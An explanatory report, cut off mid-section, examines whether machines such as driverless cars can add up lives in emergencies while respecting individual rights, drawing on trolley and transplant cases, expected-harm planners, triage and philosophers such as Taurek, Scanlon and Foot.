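# Can machines add up lives in emergencies and still respect individual rights?

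## What is an aggregative rule, and why test it on emergencies and rights?

An aggregative rule is a decision rule that ranks options by the sum of the benefits or harms to everyone affected. Utilitarianism, the moral theory of Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) and John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), uses such a sum, but a rule can add up harms without including the rest of the theory. Aggregative rules are appealing for machines that work in emergencies, where there may be only seconds to act and no way to save everyone, because a sum nearly always gives an answer. In other settings, the same sum gives answers that most people find appalling, as the following two cases show.

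In the first case, the brakes of a driverless car fail in heavy traffic. In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022), the car can either hit a wall and kill its passengers or stay on course and kill two pedestrians. A slightly larger version, the brake-failure case, is more useful. Five pedestrians are crossing ahead, and the car can stay on course and kill them, hit a wall on the left and kill its two passengers, or mount the pavement on the right and kill one person standing there. If each death counts as one unit of harm, the totals are five, two and one, so the rule sends the car onto the pavement.

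In the second case, five hospital patients will soon die without organ transplants. One needs a heart, one a liver, one a pair of lungs, and two need a kidney each. A healthy man who comes in for a routine check-up is a perfect match for all five, and a surgeon could kill him to save them. Philosophers usually call this case Transplant, and MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023), in *The Rights Objection*, adapt it from a 1976 paper by Judith Jarvis Thomson. A plainer name is the forced organ donation case, since the man has not agreed to anything. Killing him would result in one death instead of five, so the rule that required turning the car also requires the surgeon to kill him.

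The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry stipulates for this case that the five recover fully, the source of the organs stays secret, nobody catches or punishes the surgeon, and the surgeon knows all this with high probability. Without these stipulations, a utilitarian could easily reply that patients who feared for their lives would stop going to hospitals, which would change the total. Even with them, most people still find the result abominable, whereas the car's turn onto the pavement looks at least defensible. Whether and how the two cases really differ is debatable, but an aggregative rule that counts only deaths cannot distinguish them.

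### Taking utilitarianism apart

Whether an engineer who isn't a utilitarian can ignore the hospital case depends on which part of utilitarianism causes the trouble. *Elements and Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists four parts. Consequentialism is the view that one ought always to promote overall value, so whether an act is right depends on its outcome and not on the type of act it is. Welfarism is the view that the value of an outcome depends only on the well-being of the individuals in it. Impartiality means that a given amount of well-being has the same value no matter whose it is. Aggregationism is the view that the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of the lives it contains.

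The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* entry gives the famous slogan of impartiality as "every man to count for one, nobody for more than one". Mulgan's *Utilitarianism* quotes a wording from Bentham's works in which each "individual in the country tells for one". Under either wording, the passenger who paid for the car has the same weight in the sum as the stranger on the pavement.

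The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the classic theory more finely, into eleven claims, and notes that most pairs of them are logically independent. For example, one can accept the adding without accepting that pleasure is the only good, or that actual outcomes matter rather than likely ones. An engineer can therefore keep the adding and reject many of the other claims.

The rule that counts only deaths is aggregative. For each option, it adds 1 for each person who dies and 0 for each who survives, then picks the option with the lowest total. It needs no theory of well-being, counts deaths equally at any age, and ignores injuries. People can use it in a self-driving car without believing that lying or breaking promises is wrong only because of its effects. Much of the traditional criticism of utilitarianism, including the debate over whether pleasure is all that matters, therefore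 doesn't apply to it. The hospital case still does, because that objection applies to any agent that chooses by the total.

Some unit still has to go into the sum. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed how computer scientists turn ethical theories into what they call "operationalizable rules", meaning rules that a system can apply. They found that a designer needs a definition of welfare, or of whatever good the principle aims at, before applying it. They also found that the field had discussed some principles far more than others. Their tables list 22 works under utilitarianism and two under Do No Harm. The authors suggest that researchers reach for utilitarianism because it is well known, which is a fact about researchers and no evidence that the rule suits machines. (Their searches ended in May 2022, so the balance may have shifted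 since.)

Some philosophers reject adding losses together. They say we should save one life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache. Utilitarians reply that enough headaches would outweigh the life, and point out that societies already let people drive at speeds that kill people for the sake of convenience. Every loss in the two cases above is a death, so leaving headaches out of the sum would not change either answer.

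A real car also has only estimates of who will die, and the usual remedy is to multiply each outcome by its probability before adding. *Elements and Types of Utilitarianism* illustrates this with a choice between a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 50% chance of saving 150. The first option saves 100 people on average and the second saves 75, so the rule selects the first, even though it saves nobody nine times out of ten. Expected harm is calculated the same way, by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding the results.

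Utilitarians also disagree about whether to add up the well-being produced by individual acts or by general rules. Act utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces more well-being than any other available act. Rule utilitarians hold that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good.

An aggregative rule can be a standard for judging acts or a procedure for choosing them, and the difference matters more for machines than for people. Most utilitarians did not mean the sum to be worked out on the spot. Bentham wrote that one should not expect people to go through the calculation before every moral judgment. On this view, the total determines whether an act is right even if nobody calculates it, much as the laws of physics govern a golf ball's flight whether or not the golfer knows any physics. People who try to calculate may make mistakes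 and do worse than people who follow ordinary moral habits, in which case the standard itself gives them a reason not to calculate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other utilitarians, who judge acts by their foreseeable consequences, do treat the theory as a procedure for deciding.

Software in a car is only a decision procedure, so someone who installs an aggregative rule there cannot defend it with the golfer example. They would have to show that when this machine adds up lives, with its sensors and in the time it has, it causes less harm than it would by following a simpler instruction such as "brake and stay in lane". Even a convinced utilitarian could doubt that.

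### Rights and constraints

The usual explanation of the hospital case is that the visitor has a right not to be killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* entry gives the standard analysis of this kind of right, which goes back to the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld: one person has a claim that another do something if and only if the other owes that person a duty to do it. An employee's claim to her wages matches her employer's duty to pay her. The duty can also be to refrain from something, as when a child's claim not to be abused matches a duty that everybody else has. The surgeon likewise owes the visitor a duty not to kill him, so killing him would wrong him in particular, whatever its effect on the total.

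Hohfeld's formula specifies to whom a duty is owed, but not how much weight it carries. Most writers add that rights carry a lot of weight. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called them trumps over collective goals, and Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), called them side constraints on the pursuit of goals. Both views fit a working definition of a right as a person's claim not to be treated in a certain way, where a better total outcome is not enough by itself to override the claim.

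The phrase "by itself" allows that a right can sometimes be overridden. Brink (2023), in *Two Conceptions of Rights*, argues that people use the word "right" in two senses, often without noticing. In the first, a right is an input to a moral debate, an especially important reason that usually settles the matter but that other reasons can override. In the second, a right is the outcome of the debate, whatever a person is entitled to once everything has been weighed, so nothing can override it. Brink thinks both senses are legitimate. But only the first is much use to someone writing a decision rule, because a machine can't use a right to reach a verdict if the right is only determined by that verdict.

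A constraint is a right written into a decision rule as a limit that removes options before any adding up. If the surgeon's rule includes a constraint against killing a patient for his organs, the operation is ruled out. Five deaths is a worse total than one, but the totals are never compared because only one option remains. If the rule instead counted the violation of a right as a harm in the sum, even a large one, a large enough benefit could always outweigh it.

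Philosophers disagree about how strong a constraint should be. Brink calls a constraint absolute if no amount of good could justify breaking it, and moderate if enough good could. A moderate constraint can forbid a surgeon to kill one patient to save two, but still allow someone to kill one innocent person to save a very large number of people.

The wording of a constraint matters at least as much. A broad constraint such as "never take an option that kills someone" works well in the hospital, where the surgeon can always refrain from operating, but in the brake-failure case it rules out all three options. To help there, a constraint has to prohibit some ways of causing death and not others.

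The appeal to rights draws on an older objection to any adding of gains and losses across people. A person may sensibly accept pain now to avoid worse pain later. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians extend this reasoning from one life to a whole society, as though its members were parts of a single person. Nozick agreed, arguing that no social being gains when one man dies for five, because "there are only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives."

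The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* entry argues that this is too lenient toward Nozick. A utilitarian need not believe that society is a single being. She can start from the claim that less harm is better than more, whoever suffers it, and treat individual prudence as the special case in which one person bears all the harm. Rawls and Nozick then have to show that harms and benefits can be weighed against each other only within a single life, and the fact that people are separate does not alone show this.

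Nozick held that no life outweighs others and that nobody may be sacrificed for the rest. If he is right, that counts against both the surgeon's action and sending the car onto the pavement. Anyone who wants the machine to save the greater number on the road but spare the hospital visitor needs a narrower argument.

### Adding harms and adding opinions

Some of the literature on "aggregation" in machine ethics is about asking the public what a machine should do, which might seem a way to avoid all this. But a voting rule combines opinions about what should happen, mostly from people who will never be anywhere near the accident, whereas an aggregative rule in the sense used so far adds up what happens to the people affected.

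Fioravanti and colleagues describe a four-step procedure that Noothigattu and colleagues proposed in 2018. Human voters first compare pairs of alternatives. A learning algorithm then builds a model of each voter's preferences, and the third step combines those models into one that approximates everyone's preferences over all the alternatives, including ones nobody has voted on. When the car meets a dilemma, a voting rule applied to this combined model picks the option, and none of the four steps requires anyone to measure harm.

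Adding up wellbeing can give the same result as a vote. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a host must choose one flavour of ice cream for ten guests, of whom seven like chocolate and three like vanilla. If everyone gets equal pleasure from their preferred flavour, chocolate produces more total wellbeing and would also win a show of hands. But if chocolate makes the three seriously ill, vanilla produces more total wellbeing, even though chocolate would still win if the seven voted by taste.

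In the brake-failure case, the two rules could disagree in the other direction. Suppose 60 of 100 voters rank hitting the wall first, because the person on the pavement was in no danger until the car turned. Under the plurality rule, which picks the option that most voters put first, the car hits the wall and two people die. Adding up lives would have favored the pavement, where one person dies. The voters' rankings reflect something very like a right, so the plurality rule can respect it without anyone having to define it. If voters were prejudiced against the old or the poor, the result would reflect that too.

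Voting also has a technical weakness that summing lacks. With three options, one majority can prefer the first to the second, another the second to the third, and a third the third to the first. Fioravanti and colleagues prove that when the model of preferences has no such cycles, many well-known voting rules select the same best option, so a designer can worry less about which rule to install. This result doesn't show that the voters were right about the person on the pavement, and the researchers offer the method as an approximation for use when nobody has agreed ethical principles to supply.

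Preference utilitarianism can be confusing because it falls between the two. It measures a person's good by how far their preferences are satisfied, so preferences do go into the sum, but as benefits and losses to the people who hold them, weighted by strength. This weighting requires some way of comparing how strong different people's preferences are, which isn't needed for ballots that record only an order of preference.

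### Why emergencies?

A compromise that adds up lives in emergencies and lets rights govern the rest of life must specify either which emergencies count or what an emergency permits and to whom. Otherwise, it can't allow the car to turn while forbidding the surgeon to operate. The five patients in the hospital case are in an emergency in the ordinary sense, just as the pedestrians are, because they are about to die and prompt action would save them.

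The definition of an emergency matters more for a machine, because the machine will act on whatever definition it has. A system that may add up lives only in an emergency could mistake a faulty sensor reading for one and set aside a person's rights when nobody was in danger.

This report asks three questions. Can an aggregative rule guide a machine that has seconds to act and cannot save everyone? Can such a rule, perhaps amended or constrained, protect a person whose death would improve the total? And can anyone define an emergency well enough for a machine to act on the definition?

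## How would a machine add up harms, and which harms may be added?

A machine that minimises expected harm goes through the same five steps each time it has to choose:

1. List the actions still available, such as braking in lane or steering left.
2. Predict what each action could do to everyone nearby.
3. Estimate, for each person, the probability of harm and how severe the harm would be.
4. Multiply each person's probability by the severity, and add up the results.
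5. Take the action with the lowest total.

For an action *a* that could affect *n* people, the total is

H(a) = p₁(a) × s₁(a) + p₂(a) × s₂(a) + … + pₙ(a) × sₙ(a)

Here p₁(a) is the probability that the action harms the first person, and s₁(a) is the severity of that harm, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 1 (death). If someone could suffer several different harms, the machine multiplies the probability of each by its severity and adds the results. Suppose a cyclist has a 0.3 chance of a broken leg, which the designer has given a severity of 0.2, and a 0.1 chance of death. His expected harm is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.16.

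If every harm is a death, all the severities are 1 and the total is the sum of the probabilities. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) warn in *Quantifying Harm* that this sum can mislead. A policy that is certain to harm one particular person has the same total, 1, as a policy that gives each of *n* people a 1/*n* chance of the same harm, but most people feel very differently about the two.

### The brake-failure case with probabilities

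In the earlier version of the brake-failure case, the car could predict with certainty who would die. In this version, it has only estimates, and there are three pedestrians ahead, one passenger in the car and one bystander on the pavement.

| Option | Who is at risk | Chance of death for each | Sum | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | Three pedestrians | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
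| Hit the barrier | One passenger | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mount the pavement | One bystander | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The aggregative rule sends the car onto the pavement, because that option has the lowest sum, 0.7 expected deaths. If the designer adds a constraint against endangering uninvolved people, the pavement is no longer an option, and the car hits the barrier. If the designer instead minimises the highest risk to any one person, the car stays in lane, since no pedestrian faces a risk above 0.6. Compared with the plain sum, the constraint adds 0.2 expected deaths, and minimising the highest individual risk adds 1.1.

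Minimising the highest individual risk is related to maximin, the rule that selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Strict maximin ignores probabilities, so it can't decide this case, where somebody might die whatever the car does. Minimising the highest individual risk does give an answer, and it has some appeal because nobody faces a greater risk than the most endangered person would under any other option. But it ignores how many people face that risk. If thirty pedestrians were in the road, each with a 0.6 risk of death, the car would still stay in its lane, with 18 expected deaths, to spare one bystander a risk of 0.7.

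The sum is sensitive in a different way, because the pavement's total is only 0.2 lower than the barrier's and a modest error in the estimates could change who gets hit. If the car had underestimated its airbags and the passenger's real risk was 0.65, it would have endangered the bystander needlessly. If the pedestrians were likely enough to jump clear that each had less than about a 0.23 chance of dying, staying in lane would have the lowest total.

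The sum also doesn't reflect whether the pedestrians' risks are linked. All three might live or all three might die, depending on whether the car stops in time, or their fates might be independent. The expected number of deaths is 1.8 either way, but the chance that at least one of them dies is 0.6 if they live or die together and about 0.94 if their fates are independent. A designer who wanted to minimise the chance of any death would keep the car in lane in the first case and send it onto the pavement in the second.

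### What should the severity scale measure?

The formula doesn't define what counts as a large harm, and even utilitarians could define it in several ways. Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, coded three utilitarian rules for driverless-car dilemmas. The first saves the most lives, including those of pets, the second saves the most human lives, and the third saves the most years of human life. To calculate those years, they assumed that children are 10, adults 35 and seniors 60, and that everyone lives to 85.

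These assumptions give a child 75 more years and a senior 25. If a car must hit either one child or two seniors, it would save the seniors if it counted lives, but the child if it counted years, since 75 is more than 50. A manufacturer that calls its car "utilitarian" therefore hasn't specified whom the car would hit. Kuilman and colleagues combined these rules with three non-utilitarian ones in a voting scheme and concluded that the outcome depended heavily on how they had formulated each principle.

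*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes JEREMY, an early program that implemented hedonistic act utilitarianism by picking the action with the greatest net pleasure for everyone affected. In response to the usual criticisms of act utilitarianism, its makers built a second system, W.D., which weighs several duties against each other, following the philosopher W. D. Ross.

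Dyoub and colleagues summarise an early healthcare example that also involves a form of forced organ donation. Researchers wrote several candidate ethical codes in formal logic and used a theorem prover to compare them. Under the "harsh utilitarian" code, a robot ended one patient's life support to secure his organs for five other people. Under the most benevolent code, the robot left him alone. The logic made it easy to see what each code implied, but people still had to decide which code the robots should follow.

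### The Geisslinger planner

The best-known attempt to put expected harm into driving software is a trajectory planner, the part of a driverless car that decides where the car will go over the next few seconds. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes the planner, whose code is open source. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

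At each time step, the planner generates many trajectories and calculates the risk each one poses to every road user. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk. It then calculates a penalty for each trajectory in the highest level that contains any, follows the one with the lowest penalty, and starts again at the next time step.

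Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm estimate depends on how much a collision would change a person's speed, which depends on the masses, speeds and angle. For instance, if a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the formula gives a change of about 9.5 metres per second for the pedestrian and 0.5 for the car. A statistical model fitted to American crash records uses that change and the area of impact to estimate the probability of serious injury, which serves as the harm score. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left out age, gender and quality of life.

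The planner's risk cost is a weighted mixture of several terms:

- **Total risk:** the sum of everyone's risks, divided by the number of road users.
- **Equality:** the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- **Worst-off:** the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, regardless of its probability. This is the maximin term, which Geisslinger and colleagues trace to Rawls.
- **Responsibility:** a discount on the risks of people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule. Motor vehicles get a small discount however they behave, because their mass brings risk into traffic.

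The formulas are public, so anyone can apply them to the brake-failure case. If every death counts as a harm of 1, the first three terms have equal weight and responsibility is left out, the costs are as follows.

| Option | Total risk | Equality | Worst-off | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 | 1.72 |
| Hit the barrier | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1 | 1.54 |
| Mount the pavement | 0.14 | 0.28 | 1 | 1.42 |

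The mixture sends the car onto the pavement, just like the plain sum. The worst-off term makes no difference, because somebody might die under every option. The equality term favours hitting the bystander, and it scores the barrier and the lane the same even though staying in lane has twice the expected deaths. None of the three terms reflects that the bystander was in no danger until the car turned. A large enough responsibility discount on the passenger's risk would send the car into the barrier instead, but somebody has to choose the size of that discount.

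The equality term can also lead the planner to choose an option that is worse for some people and better for nobody. Suppose one option puts a single person out of five at a risk of 0.9, and another puts all five at 0.9. If equality weighed more than twice as much as total risk, the planner would choose the second option because everyone's risk is equal. Equal weights avoid this, but Geisslinger and colleagues used those only as an example and want society to decide the real ones.

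They tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a "selfish" planner, which minimised only its own vehicle's risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical planner kept the car's own risk close to its level under the selfish planner and considerably lowered the risk to others, above all to pedestrians and cyclists. The benefit was less clear in the harm from simulated crashes, which was similar for road users outside the car under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers put this down to imprecise risk modelling and the small number of accidents. They couldn't test the responsibility term because the simulated traffic did not react to the car.

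### Later planners

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) criticises the Geisslinger planner for estimating every risk from the car's own point of view. A driverless car overtaking another vehicle may predict exactly where both will be, while the other driver has not seen it in her blind spot. A manoeuvre that the car rates as safe can therefore be risky for her. The paper also reports an objection from *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can conflict.

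Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that can minimise the car's own risk, the risk to everyone else, or the average of the two, which they call the collective risk. They ran it in 683 simulated scenarios, most of them at T-junctions. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, minimising the collective risk raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered every other road user's by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only the risk to everyone else did worst overall, because it put the car in significant danger without consistently reducing the others' risk much further.

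This is good evidence that including other people in the sum changes how a car drives, and that it need not leave the passengers much worse off. It isn't yet evidence about injuries, because the percentages are based on the planner's own risk calculations, the other vehicles did not react, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about the car.

In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) added up harm in a simulated emergency. Three vehicles are following each other closely when the first brakes as hard as it can. If the middle vehicle also brakes hard, it can cause a worse crash at the back, because the last vehicle brakes later and less strongly. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a reward signal, to find a braking pattern with the lowest total harm across all three vehicles. They measured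 harm by the square of the difference in speed at impact, adjusted for mass.

In 10,000 random cases, maximum braking produced an average harm of 33.6 and a collision 94% of the time. An earlier method, which calculates the best constant braking force, reduced these to 9.9 and 85%. The learned controllers, with the earlier method as a fallback, had an average harm of about 5.6 or 5.7 and collisions in 59% to 60% of cases. In one scenario, the learned controller made the middle vehicle speed up briefly before braking, which few human drivers would think of.

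Adding up harms is about as uncontroversial here as anywhere, because all three vehicles were in danger from the start and the middle one cannot shift that danger onto an uninvolved person. We can learn a lot from Wang and colleagues' results about whether a machine can reduce total harm quickly, but very little about whether it may do so by hitting a bystander.

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) trained a driving system with a penalty that combined the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm. The training gave extra weight to rare, high-risk events, and the system was tested on recorded traffic with cyclists and pedestrians. The paper reports that the system reduced this ethical risk compared with baseline methods and maintained driving performance.

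### Do real vehicles ever face such choices?

In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) argues that the brake-failure case and similar cases misrepresent how driverless cars work. The standard philosophical case involves one choice with a known outcome, whereas a car makes a long sequence of choices with incomplete information. Roff expects the car to use a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making decisions when a system can't observe the whole state of the world. The system assigns probabilities to the possible states, updates them with each observation, and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward over time.

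Roff is right that when a car's brakes fail, it isn't certain that a pedestrian will die, and the car may revise its plan several times before it hits anything. But an expected-harm rule doesn't require certainty, and the Geisslinger planner recalculates at every time step without having to classify any situation as a dilemma. It still has to distribute risk between people. When a car passes a cyclist, leaving a few more centimetres of room brings it closer to oncoming traffic and shifts a little risk from the cyclist to others. Someone has to decide how the planner should weigh those risks, and Roff herself wants the debate to focus on the objectives engineers choose for the system.

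Roff's point about training is harder to answer. A learning system needs many examples in which somebody has already labelled the right answer. She notes that philosophers have not agreed on what to do in the trolley problem, and says the mathematics can't help a designer who doesn't know which outcome to reward.

Computing time is another limit. Solving a partially observable Markov decision process exactly takes a lot of computation, and some problems are intractable, so engineers simplify their model of the world or search for an approximate answer. Roff points out that an approximation isn't guaranteed to give the best choice. Even adding up risks takes many calculations. With 1,000 candidate trajectories, 20 road users and 30 moments in time, a planner must calculate 600,000 collision probabilities before it can compare any totals, and it must start again when new sensor readings arrive.

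The Geisslinger planner simplifies this problem in three ways. It compares only the trajectories it has sampled, so it can't select a better one between them. It represents each road user's risk along a trajectory by the highest value at any moment, because the chances of colliding with the same person at successive moments aren't independent. The only uncertainty it accounts for is how other road users will move. These simplifications make it fast enough to use. Cosmos' *Who should the autonomous vehicle kill?* quotes Geisslinger as saying that it selects among thousands of possible behaviours in a fraction of a second. Such a machine therefore minimises an estimate of expected harm over only the options it evaluated, and a defence of the aggregative rule has to allow for this.

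### The case for counting lives

Emergency medicine provides the strongest support for counting lives. After a train crash or an explosion, rescuers may have more casualties than they can treat, so they use mass-casualty triage to sort them so that as many as possible survive. In START, a protocol that a hospital and fire department in California developed in the 1980s, rescuers first ask everyone who can walk to move to one side. They then spend less than a minute checking the breathing, circulation and mental state of each remaining casualty. If someone isn't breathing, the rescuer opens the airway. If that doesn't restore breathing, the rescuer tags the person as dead or beyond help and moves on.

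On an ordinary day, paramedics would spend a long time trying to resuscitate that person. Suppose the attempt would take twenty minutes and have a 5% chance of success. In that time, they could stop the bleeding of four other people and raise each one's chance of survival by 50 percentage points. Attempting the resuscitation would save 0.05 lives on average, while treating the other four would save 2. It isn't callous to leave the first patient, and staying with him out of devotion would be a terrible mistake.

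Triage also shows why people might accept adding up lives even though they could be among those not saved. Suppose six passengers know that a crash will leave one of them trapped and five bleeding, and that rescuers can save either the one or the five. If nobody knows who will be where, each has a five in six chance of survival if the rescuers save the most people, one in six if they save the trapped passenger, and one in two if they toss a coin. Thinking only of their own survival, all six would choose to save the most people.

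This argument depends on the passengers having equal chances of ending up in each position. If one were a wheelchair user and far more likely to be trapped, she would have good reason to refuse. A driverless car raises the same problem, since pedestrians and cyclists know in advance that they will be outside it.

The argument could also justify killing people for their organs. A healthy person is more likely to need an organ one day than to be killed for theirs, so forced donation might improve everyone's prospects. The philosopher John Harris described such a scheme, the "survival lottery", in 1975. Triage is much less troubling, because the rescuers injure nobody and don't use anyone's body to save somebody else. START also doesn't have them take treatment away from one patient to give it to others, as a doctor does when moving a ventilator from one patient to another. The argument supports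 counting lives when deciding whom to help, but sending a car onto the pavement needs further justification, because it kills someone who would otherwise have been fine.

### Do the numbers count at all?

In his 1977 article "Should the Numbers Count?", John Taurek rejected even the case for triage. In his example, six people will die without a drug. One, David, needs all of it, while the other five need only a fifth each. Taurek thought that an owner of the drug who liked David could permissibly give it to him. If the owner had no special tie to any of the six, Taurek would toss a coin to give them all an equal chance.

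Taurek reasoned that a loss is always a loss to somebody. David would lose his life without the drug, and so would each of the five, but nobody would suffer five deaths. If the drug were David's own, few people would say he had to give it up, because his life matters more to him than the five strangers' lives do. Taurek asked why a bystander should see things differently when no single person stands to lose more than David does.

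The usual reply starts with a rescuer who can save only one of two people. Their claims are equal, so a coin toss seems fair. If a second person joins one side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, the new person could complain that his presence made no difference. T. M. Scanlon accepted an argument of this sort in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), so he could hold that rescuers should save the larger group without adding up its members' losses. Michael Otsuka objected that the extra person changes the decision only in combination with the other person on that side, which looks like adding their claims together.

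A machine may face the same kind of choice many times. In a hundred emergencies with one person on one side and five on the other, always saving the larger group leads to 100 deaths, while tossing Taurek's coin leads to 300 on average. This wouldn't have persuaded Taurek, who denied that the larger figure was worse in any sense that binds a rescuer. But he allowed that a coastguard captain might have to follow a policy of saving the larger group, if the people with a claim on the boat could have agreed to that policy beforehand. A city's ambulance dispatch system is much more like the captain than like the owner of the drug. On this point the triage argument seems stronger than Taurek's denial.

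### Small losses and large ones

Scanlon's best-known case is about losses of unequal size. Jones, a technician, is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand, and he is getting painful electric shocks. To free him, his colleagues would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match will last another hour, and his injury won't get worse if they wait.

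If each viewer's lost enjoyment has any weight at all, a large enough audience would outweigh Jones's pain, and the station should leave him there. Scanlon thought this was plainly wrong. In his view, a principle must be one that nobody could reasonably reject, and objections to it come from individuals. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while any viewer can object only to missing fifteen minutes of football. Her loss is no worse if a billion others miss it too.

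Comparing only individual objections seems too strict when the losses are closer in size. If rescuers can either save one person's life or save a thousand people from paralysis, it is hard to believe that the number facing paralysis doesn't matter. Limited aggregation is an attempt to keep both judgments. Alex Voorhoeve gave it a precise form in "How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?" (2014). Each person has a claim to help, which is stronger the more she stands to lose and the worse off she would be without help. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. The rescuer discards the irrelevant claims, adds up the rest for each group, and helps the group with the largest total.

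Voorhoeve decided which claims are relevant by asking what a person could permissibly do for her own sake. She could perhaps save her own leg rather than a stranger's life, so the loss of a leg is relevant to a death. She could not let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches aren't relevant to a death, however many there are.

This rule is easy to program, but its pairwise choices can form a cycle. Suppose a death counts as 1, a lost leg as 0.3 and a lost finger as 0.05, and that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. Saving four legs, with a total of 1.2, then outweighs saving one life. Saving thirty fingers, with a total of 1.5, outweighs saving the four legs. But saving one life outweighs saving the thirty fingers, because losing a finger is only a twentieth as serious as dying and so is not relevant.

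When all three options are available, a machine following the rule saves the legs, because the threatened death makes the fingers irrelevant. If the dying person then turns out to be unreachable, the machine saves the fingers instead, even though it was never going to save that person. Voorhoeve accepted that the right choice between two options can depend on what else is available. This may be harmless in a person, but if a machine falsely detected someone in mortal danger, the error could change whom it helped among the people who were actually there.

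Alastair Norcross rejects limited aggregation and argues that enough headaches outweigh a death. Beckers and colleagues set out his argument with three events. In A, one person dies prematurely. In B, five million people have moderate headaches. In C, five million people each face a one in a million risk of death. Most people think A is worse than B, however many headaches there are. They also think C is worse than A, since C leads to five deaths on average. But people with headaches readily drive to a shop for painkillers, which carries about a one in a million risk of death, so B seems worse than C. These judgments can't all be right, and Norcross rejects the first.

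Beckers and colleagues reply that C is two different events. Norcross describes a city exposed to a poisonous gas to show that C is worse than a death, and people overestimate small risks that are new and frightening, as this one is. He describes driving to show that C is better than the headaches, and driving is so familiar that people treat its risk as zero. If each probability is first adjusted by a weighting function that reflects these habits, the ranking is no longer circular.

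That may well explain the judgments without justifying them. A one in a million chance of death is equally bad whether it comes from gas or from traffic, and a machine that copied how people weigh dangers would take more care over whichever one was in the news. A better reply to Norcross is that each driver accepts a risk to cure her own headache. It doesn't follow that we may let a stranger die to spare other people headaches, unless gains and losses to different people can be combined in the way that Rawls and Nozick denied.

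The dispute could matter in a real emergency, such as when a driverless tram with 200 standing passengers has a man on the track ahead. Braking as hard as possible will save him but bruise all 200, while braking gently will kill him. If the designer has scored a bruise at 0.006 and a death at 1, the bruises add up to 1.2 and the tram brakes gently, killing the man. Limited aggregation rules this out, because a bruise isn't relevant to a death. A utilitarian would say that the designer got the scale wrong, since 0.006 implies that 167 bruises are about as bad as a death. If a bruise were scored at one millionth of a death, adding up the harms would also save the man, because no tram carries a million people. A sensible severity scale and limited aggregation will therefore give the same answer in most single emergencies.

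They give different answers on general policies, where small losses to millions of people add up. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a manufacturer has to decide whether its cars should drive at the speed limit, with a one in a million chance of a fatal accident per trip, or at 80% of it, with half that chance. With the values Beckers and colleagues assign to time and death, the sum favours the slower speed, but most people prefer the faster one. As long as some trajectory stays below the maximum acceptable risk, the Geisslinger planner includes comfort and travel time in the same cost function as danger to people. In an emergency, when no valid trajectory is left, it drops both and counts only risk, so a passenger's comfort is never weighed against a pedestrian's life.

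None of these views solves the problem of the visitor in the hospital. Limited aggregation does not rule out forced organ donation, because every loss is a life and five relevant claims outweigh one. Scanlon's argument for saving the larger group doesn't separate the hospital case from the road case either, if all that matters is how much each person stands to lose. Taurek's view would remove the numerical case for operating, but also the numerical case for saving five people on the road instead of one.

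## Why does killing one for his organs seem wrong when turning a vehicle may not?

The comparison between a surgeon and a runaway vehicle comes from Philippa Foot's 1967 essay on abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Foot thought it obvious that the driver should steer towards the one man. Yet most people would be appalled if a judge had an innocent man executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages, or if doctors killed someone to make a serum that would save several patients.

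Foot first considered an explanation from Catholic moral theology, the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, one may sometimes cause a harm one merely foresees, even if it would be wrong to aim at that harm as an end or a means. The tram driver doesn't aim at the man's death. If the man found a foothold on the tunnel wall and survived, the driver wouldn't get out and hit him with a crowbar. The judge, however, needs his victim to die, so if the hanging failed he would have to find another way to kill him.

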